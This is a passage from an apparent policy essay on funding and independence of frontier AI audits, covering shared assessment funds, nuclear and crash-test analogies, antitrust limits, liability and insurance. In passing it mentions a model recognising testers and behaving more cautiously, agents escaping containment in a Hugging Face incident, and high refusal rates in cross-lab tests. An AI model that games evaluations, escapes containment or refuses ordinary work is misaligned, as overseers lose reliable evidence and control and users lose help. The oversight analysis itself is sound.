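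The American government has given its centre less protection. The administration told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Developers can still fix the problems the centre reports to them privately, but nobody else can read about them.

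The centre has also struggled to keep a director. One lasted four days in the spring, after White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, even though he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. His successor resigned within months. Concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable, but a government that rejects everyone who recently worked at a developer will find few people who understand frontier models.

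In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that three senior officials from the centre were due to move to the White House. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* attributes this to two unnamed former officials. Critics feared that the White House would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

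Much of the federal testing system is now secret. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for cyber ability and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch an error, and proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the work. These centres have secure buildings and take no money from developers.

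That proposal would keep dangerous details secret while giving the agency a second opinion. The general rules seem to have less need for secrecy. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

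### What developers share among themselves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance and runs a voluntary arrangement for members to exchange safety information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of that arrangement are public. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether members tell each other about serious flaws or only share what they already planned to publish.

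The founders and several philanthropists also created the AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with more than $10 million for independent research. That was useful money for a small field, but the fund doesn't provide an auditor for every member, and its grants don't entitle researchers to see unreleased models.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual reliability, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse.

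Unlike a paid auditor, a rival gains nothing by flattering Larch and might gain customers by embarrassing it. But in an exchange, each company knows that the other is about to publish a report on its models, so both have a reason to soften their criticism. The 2025 exchange also left out unreleased models, internal records and other companies' products. Both companies did find gaps in their own tests, and the exchange cost them little more than staff time.

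Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a more permanent arrangement in Tech Policy Press. Each leading company would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, as the central fund in Gujarat did. Assessors would rotate between companies and could report interference through a protected channel.

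Five contributors would supply $50 million to $250 million a year. Continuous high-assurance auditing at five developers would cost about $20 million on the earlier assumptions, so the fund would probably run short of qualified people before it ran short of money. However, capital spending may be the wrong base for the charge. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company has little capital spending, and would pay less than a rival that trained the same model in its own data centre.

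The proposal's larger weakness is that it relies on companies volunteering. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could recruit the first members and provide the initial funding. A developer that disliked an assessment could stop paying, or keep paying and refuse the assessor access. A law could turn the same formula into a levy, but requiring developers to give access to whichever assessor the fund chose would matter at least as much as the money.

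### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

Industries have set up shared inspection bodies before. Koivula and Tlaie write that after a boiler explosion killed a worker at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect steam boilers, and that it grew into today's TÜV testing companies. The evidence about two American bodies is better.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and give it a rating. INPO tells chief executives how their plants compare with the others. The public never sees the ratings, but the operators' own insurance company uses them to set premiums, so operators pay more for a bad rating.

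The political scientist Joseph Rees called these companies "hostages of each other" in his 1994 book on INPO. Another serious accident at any plant could have shut them all down, which gave good operators a reason to pressure bad ones.

American reactors ran at about 56% of their full capacity in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from more than seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. These improvements weren't all due to INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and owners earn more money when their reactors run more reliably.

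The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure needed the regulator's backing to work. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company changed its leadership. INPO and the Commission also both failed to catch a hole the size of a football that acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers there found it in 2002.

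A disaster at one AI developer could bring strict rules or lost customers for all, so developers have some stake in each other's safety. But the nuclear companies mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO, so they could tell another operator how to run its pumps better without losing customers. A frontier developer that explains its training methods may lose its lead. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, whereas the six Frontier Model Forum members that Felstead listed in 2025 included neither xAI nor any Chinese developer. There is also no regulator ready to shut down an AI company that ignores its peers.

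### Crash tests on cars bought from dealers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) doesn't need manufacturers to give it access to their cars, because it buys them from dealers. It crashes the cars and publishes a rating for each model, and the manufacturer can't stop it. American car insurers fund the institute because they pay when people get hurt. Few cars earned the best rating in its original frontal crash test when testing began in 1995, but nearly all do now.

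The ratings also predict who survives. In a 2011 paper, Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund compared drivers whose cars had been struck on the driver's side. Those in cars with the best side-impact rating were about 70% less likely to die than those in cars with the worst, after adjusting for differences in drivers and in vehicle type and weight. That gap is large, although Teoh and Lund were testing their own employer's ratings, and careful drivers may choose safer cars in ways the data don't capture.

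Manufacturers also learned to pass the test. In 2012 IIHS added a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and several companies strengthened that corner. When IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with the top driver-side rating, only one earned that rating again. IIHS then made the passenger-side crash a regular test. Because it had steady funding and did not need permission, it could discover the problem and correct it within a few years.

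For AI, this approach works best when anyone can download the weights. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' help, much as IIHS tests cars. Testing through a subscription to Larch 3 is less reliable because Larch can close the account, change the model overnight, or recognise the tester and make the model respond more cautiously, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions during laboratory tests. Testers cannot buy access to a model that Larch uses only internally.

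IIHS could also check its ratings against thousands of deaths in real crashes. A shared AI body could check its ratings against common failures, such as bad medical advice or fraud, but not against catastrophes.

### Captured members and common mistakes

A body that depends on its members has reasons to please them. Under Frontier Model Forum guidance, developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and the developers decide which times and depths those are. The guidance also says that outside assessment can complement internal work but can't replace it. Both positions are defensible, and both suit companies that would rather not have others decide when assessors get access.

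Rules on who governs the body help less than they seem to if members can leave each year. Suppose a developer pays a fifth of a fund's budget and can leave at any time. Even if the developer never threatens to leave, the fund's director knows that a harsh report might lose the fund that money. Requiring three years' notice would remove most of this pressure, because the fund would have time to replace the money.

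A mistake by a shared body can also affect every developer that relies on it. Suppose five separate auditors each have a 70% chance of finding a flaw that all five developers share, while a shared body with a better test has a 90% chance. If the separate auditors' errors are independent and they pass on what they find, the chance that all five miss the flaw is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, compared with 10% for the shared body.

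In practice, auditors read the same papers and copy each other's methods, so five of them are likely to catch less than five fully independent auditors would. But adding even one independent team to the shared body would cut the chance of a miss to 3%. At the earlier prices, the shared test and one separate test of Larch 3 would cost $7.2 million, compared with $16 million for five separate tests. It seems sensible to share the expensive routine tests and pay a few outsiders to look for problems those tests don't cover.

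### How much rivals may agree on

Antitrust law limits what competitors can arrange between themselves. Felstead lists several kinds of cooperation that could make AI safer, including testing each other's models, sharing information about incidents, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. The legal risk varies widely. Telling a rival about a way past its safeguards is less risky than a joint pause because it doesn't raise anyone's prices. A pause is an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which antitrust authorities normally treat with great suspicion.

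Larch accepted the three-week audit in the earlier example only because its rivals had to wait as well. If the five developers arranged that delay privately, they would be agreeing on when to release competing products, which could be challenged under antitrust law. They would have a good defence, but a company's lawyers may advise against an agreement that needs one. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety cooperation is allowed. That December, the American antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

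AI developers that set a common safety test could agree, openly or tacitly, that none of them would do more than pass it. Two groups of carmakers have faced similar charges over joint work that had a respectable technical purpose. In 1969, the US government accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case by agreeing to stop. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

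Felstead wants Congress or the antitrust agencies to specify which kinds of safety cooperation are allowed, using existing laws on joint research and information sharing as models. In the meantime, a shared body can avoid most of the antitrust risk by keeping commercial matters out of its work. It can test each model on its own schedule, tell developers about flaws without sharing prices, launch dates or training plans, and let each company decide alone how to respond. A common waiting period is safer if a legislature imposes it, because a company that obeys a law hasn't made an agreement with its rivals.

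## Liability and insurance as reasons to buy audits

A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to buy audits even without an agreement with its rivals. In the first example, the three-week audit left Larch $7 million worse off but saved outsiders $200 million on average. If Larch expected courts to make it pay 3.5% of what outsiders lose, it would break even on the audit. At 10%, it would gain $13 million.

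Even 10% may be optimistic. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that Larch was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult if a stranger used Larch 3 to plan an attack. Contracts limit claims by customers, though not by people who never signed them. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, OpenAI's standard terms cap most of what it owes a business customer at the fees from the previous twelve months.

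Skipping an audit could itself count as carelessness. In 1932, an American appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

### How a lower premium can pay for an audit

Suppose Larch buys $300 million of liability cover for a year. The insurer estimates a 5% chance of a claim for the full amount, so its expected payout is $15 million. It adds 25% for costs and profit and charges $18.75 million. If an auditor examines Larch's safeguards and Larch fixes the flaws the auditor finds, the insurer lowers its estimate to 3% and the premium to $11.25 million. The $7.5 million saving covers a $2 million audit between launches, but not the $32 million that the audit cost Larch when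 it delayed a release.

If an insurer charges Larch the same premium without checking how careful it is, Larch has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. The insurer covers the first $300 million of damages, and taking more care would not lower Larch's premium.

The saving also depends on how much of a loss the insurer would pay. Suppose a different audit cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%, and Larch has $5 billion of its own to lose.

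| Who bears the loss | Share of the $20 billion | Average yearly saving from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer, up to the policy limit | $0.3 billion | $150,000 |
| Larch, up to its assets | $5 billion | $2.5 million |
| Victims and taxpayers | $14.7 billion | $7.35 million |

The audit is worth $10 million a year, but the insurer would take less than $200,000 off the premium. Larch's own incentive to buy the audit stops growing once damages exceed $5 billion, because it loses everything whether the disaster costs $6 billion or $60 billion. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof.

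### The case for compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, wants to require developers to carry liability insurance instead of hiring their own verifiers. He argues in AI Frontiers that an insurer has an incentive to judge the danger accurately that a paid verifier lacks, because it pays the claims if it underestimates the danger and loses the client if it overestimates it. The insurer could employ the same specialists as a verifier or hire an independent evaluator, who would then answer to a company that loses money when the evaluation is wrong.

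Weil notes that Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but he thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it could injure. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who aren't customers.

Under his proposal, the government would set a minimum amount of cover. Each policy would last a year and cover the developer as a whole, so an ordinary update wouldn't need a new one. A new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment. Insurers would charge more when they couldn't tell how dangerous a system was, so a developer could lower its premium by letting evaluators examine the system. The proposal would give the developer no immunity, unlike schemes that treat a certificate as a legal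 defence.

Weil limits the argument to harms that private capital can pay for, which he calls the insurable layer. He accepts that an insurer would have no more at stake in an extreme catastrophe than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the worst risks.

He also says the government could supervise insurers without expertise in AI, since it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. This seems too optimistic. Officials would have to decide how much harm a developer could plausibly cause in order to set the minimum, and checking solvency would mean judging whether an insurer had set aside enough for a kind of loss that has never happened.

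Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes a narrower mandate that covers catastrophes but not routine errors, because customers already punish a developer for a product that doesn't work. Trout would bar developers from meeting the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that a company funds to insure itself. A captive has little independence from its parent, so it would be a poor judge of the parent's safety. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, but it didn't fund the paper.

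Both proposals depend on the law making developers pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability, since an insurer has little reason to inspect Larch if no court would make Larch pay. Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield argue in Fortune (2026) that independent verifiers would make an insurance market possible. The two ideas are compatible, because an insurer could require an audit by a licensed verifier of its choice.

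### Why an insurer might prefer not to look

*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that insurers will buy enough auditing. It concerns professional firms that use AI, such as radiology groups. Competent firms have staff who catch more of the AI's failures. Clients can't see which firms are competent, so a competent firm promises to pay damages when an error gets through. An incompetent firm couldn't afford to make the same promise because it would have to pay too often.

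An insurer covers part of the promised damages and can audit the firm's staff. The audit's precision, *q*, is the probability that it reveals how competent the firm is. If the audit reveals nothing, the insurer charges a premium based on the whole profession, which is too high for a competent firm. The insurer's expected profit on a competent firm, before the cost of the audit, is

*E* × [λ*x* + (1 + λ)(1 − *q*)(*b* − *x*)]

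Here *E* is what the insurer would expect to pay if staff caught none of the AI's failures, and λ is its markup. A competent firm misses a share *x* of the failures, and the average firm misses *b*. In Bauer's illustration, *E* is 0.27, λ is 0.25, *x* is 0.162 and *b* is 0.494. The insurer's profit on a competent firm is 0.123 without an audit and 0.011 with a perfect one, because the insurer can no longer overcharge the firm after the audit.

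The insurer, acting alone, therefore chooses an audit precision of zero. The competent firm would gain from a more precise audit because it would pay a lower premium and could offer guarantees on more jobs, which would also benefit its clients. The best precision for the insurer and the firm together is 0.065, rising to 0.080 when the clients are included. These numbers are illustrative, so only their order matters.

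Bauer's result that the insurer chooses no audit probably doesn't carry over to frontier AI. In Bauer's market only competent firms offer the guarantee, so an audit never helps the insurer avoid a bad client, and it doesn't lead to repairs that prevent claims. An insurer that covers Larch could lose $300 million on that one client and would benefit from any repairs an audit prompted. Frontier developers are also so few that the insurer would probably set each one's premium separately instead of charging an industry average.

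But a problem Bauer identifies applies here too, because an insurer doesn't collect what its audit is worth to other people. The paper suggests disclosing the insurer's checks as a separately priced part of the policy, so that those who value the checks can pay for them. It also finds that adding cover from an insurer that doesn't examine the firm makes a guarantee no better at separating competent firms from the rest. Similarly, a hospital group would learn little about Larch 3's safety from a $300 million policy if the insurer had never examined the model.

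### What insurers sold in 2026

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers often covered AI-related losses by default. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Jones Day (2026) notes that insurers don't have to use the wording, and that other policies, such as cyber insurance, may still cover some losses.

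More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. In July, the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Carrier Management (2026) that nobody yet knew how broad the exclusions would be in practice, though she expected insurers to adopt them quickly.

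Some insurers sell cover designed for AI. CFC added it to seven kinds of policy in June, and Munich Re insures against certain AI tools performing poorly. CSIS puts the highest limits for these products at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case.

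A few insurers check their customers before selling cover. Beazley asks how a company governs its AI, and Munich Re itself evaluated a mortgage-screening tool that it insures. AIUC audits companies against its own standard and attacks their systems to see what fails, then uses the results to help set prices, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*. These checks mostly concern businesses that use AI or build products on it. Reports of OpenAI's cover give only the limit and the broker's name, with no mention of an outside safety audit.

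Miles Brundage, whose paper proposed the four assurance levels, told Fortune (2026) in January that insurers could push developers to hire independent auditors. AIUC helps fund the institute he founded to promote such audits. At the end of the year, there was still little sign of insurers pushing frontier developers to hire them.

### Whether insurers prevent accidents

Insurers have reduced accidents in some industries and made them more common in others. In a 2011 paper, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks. Michigan closed a public fund that had paid for cleaning up leaks and left station owners to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. The change reduced leaks by more than 20%.

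In 2004, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia published a study of American car insurance from 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory. They found that insuring more drivers led to more road deaths. A likely reason the results for cars and tanks differ is that an insurer can check a tank's age and construction, but in those years it couldn't see how someone drove.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives more favourable examples. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Factories also modernised in those years, so insurers can't be credited with the whole decline.

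Cyber insurance may be the closest comparison to AI insurance, and experts disagree about how well it has worked. Trout says that insurers relied for years on questionnaires that customers filled in themselves, but now scan customers' systems continuously and require protections such as a second login step. CSIS argues that the market took about 20 years to mature and still never developed a way to verify security well enough to discipline customers. Insuring frontier AI is probably somewhere between insuring fuel tanks and insuring cars in the 1970s. An insurer can test Larch 3 before setting a price, but Larch can change the model the next day.

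### Pricing a disaster that hasn't happened

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there are few for AI. Known losses from AI hallucinations start at 812 Canadian dollars, the amount a chatbot's error cost Air Canada. Other AI claims have run into the billions.

Nuclear insurers also started with almost no data. By the 1970s they estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, according to Trout, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000. This is encouraging, but it is only one example. Testing an AI model is much cheaper than testing a reactor, but a test measures how often the safeguards fail, not how often anyone will exploit the failure.

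Governments could supply some of the missing information. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents. Another essay in AI Frontiers suggests copying an exercise from the American terrorism insurance programme, in which insurers estimate their losses from an imagined attack, such as a bomb that destroys much of a port. The estimates would show how much insurers could lose from an AI disaster but not how likely one is.

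Competition between insurers could also keep premiums too low. If Larch has a 2% chance per year of causing a huge loss, an insurer that ignores the risk still has an 82% chance of ten profitable years. In that time it can win clients from a more careful insurer, and the managers who set its premiums may have retired before the claim arrives. A rare loss is therefore a weak deterrent to underpricing, even though Weil is right that the insurer eventually pays for it.

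Trout proposes to avoid this competition by having developers form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The mutual could spread the cost of safety research across the industry. No single developer would control its board, but the developers would control it collectively, so the mutual might be lenient about risks they all want to take.

### Losses that arrive together

An insurer can pay for a warehouse fire because few of its customers' warehouses burn on the same day. But a flaw in one AI model could simultaneously affect every business that uses it. If an insurer had sold $10 million policies to 1,000 such businesses, it could owe $10 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

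Governments have shared such risks when private insurers wouldn't carry them alone. The American government, for example, shares very large terrorism losses with insurers, up to $100 billion a year. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for frontier AI, through which investors could also take some of the risk. Buyers of these bonds earn high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens, so they might want to see an audit first.

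A backstop pays victims, but it doesn't necessarily encourage audits. If taxpayers covered the $14.7 billion in the earlier table, neither Larch nor its insurer would gain any new reason to prevent the disaster. Weil sees a role for public backstops but also suggests sharing the cost among developers. American nuclear law does this by making every reactor owner contribute after a serious accident at any reactor. If each of Larch's four rivals had to pay up to $2 billion towards a disaster at Larch, the audit of Larch would save them $4 million a year on average. They would then have a reason to help pay for it, although each would prefer that the others paid.

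Weil also argues that better security and monitoring prevent both insurable losses and catastrophes. The argument fits the Hugging Face incident, where agents escaped their containment. It fits biological risk less well, because testing whether Larch 3 can help someone make a virus does little to prevent everyday insurance claims.

He also proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses. If Larch's agents did something that had a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, Larch might pay $200 million even though the harm never occurred. Larch would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it still could. But it would also have a strong reason not to let anyone document a near miss.

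### When an audit report becomes evidence

Larch may avoid an audit because someone could use the report against it in court. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the auditor finds a flaw that Larch doesn't fix before launch, and a 5% chance that such a flaw causes serious harm. If written proof that Larch knew about the flaw adds $500 million to the damages, the audit adds $2.5 million to Larch's expected damages, which is more than the audit's $2 million price.

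After computer break-ins, companies already try to avoid creating evidence that could be used against them in court. In 2020, a judge ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it an outside firm's report on how hackers had stolen their data. Trout writes that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This can save the insurer money on the claim while leaving the company more likely to be hacked again.

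One remedy is to make developers pay for certain catastrophes whether or not they were careless. Trout favours this no-fault approach because insurers would spend less effort on legal defence and more on preventing harm. Larch would have less to fear from a report showing that it knew about a flaw, since victims wouldn't need to prove negligence. But it could still fear a report that helped them prove its model caused the harm, or one that supported punitive damages.

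Another remedy is to limit how courts can use audit findings. American evidence rules already stop victims from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. The rules don't generally protect a report written before the accident. CSIS would model its incident database on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots report mistakes in confidence. NASA runs that system, so the agency that punishes pilots usually doesn't receive their names.

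If audit findings were completely secret, Larch could learn of a dangerous flaw, leave it unrepaired and hide the proof from the people it harmed. A law could instead protect a finding for 90 days, and for longer only if Larch repaired the flaw in that time. Courts could still obtain the logs and test results behind the finding, and regulators would see the report from the start. Ignoring an auditor's findings would then expose Larch to more legal risk than hiring the auditor.
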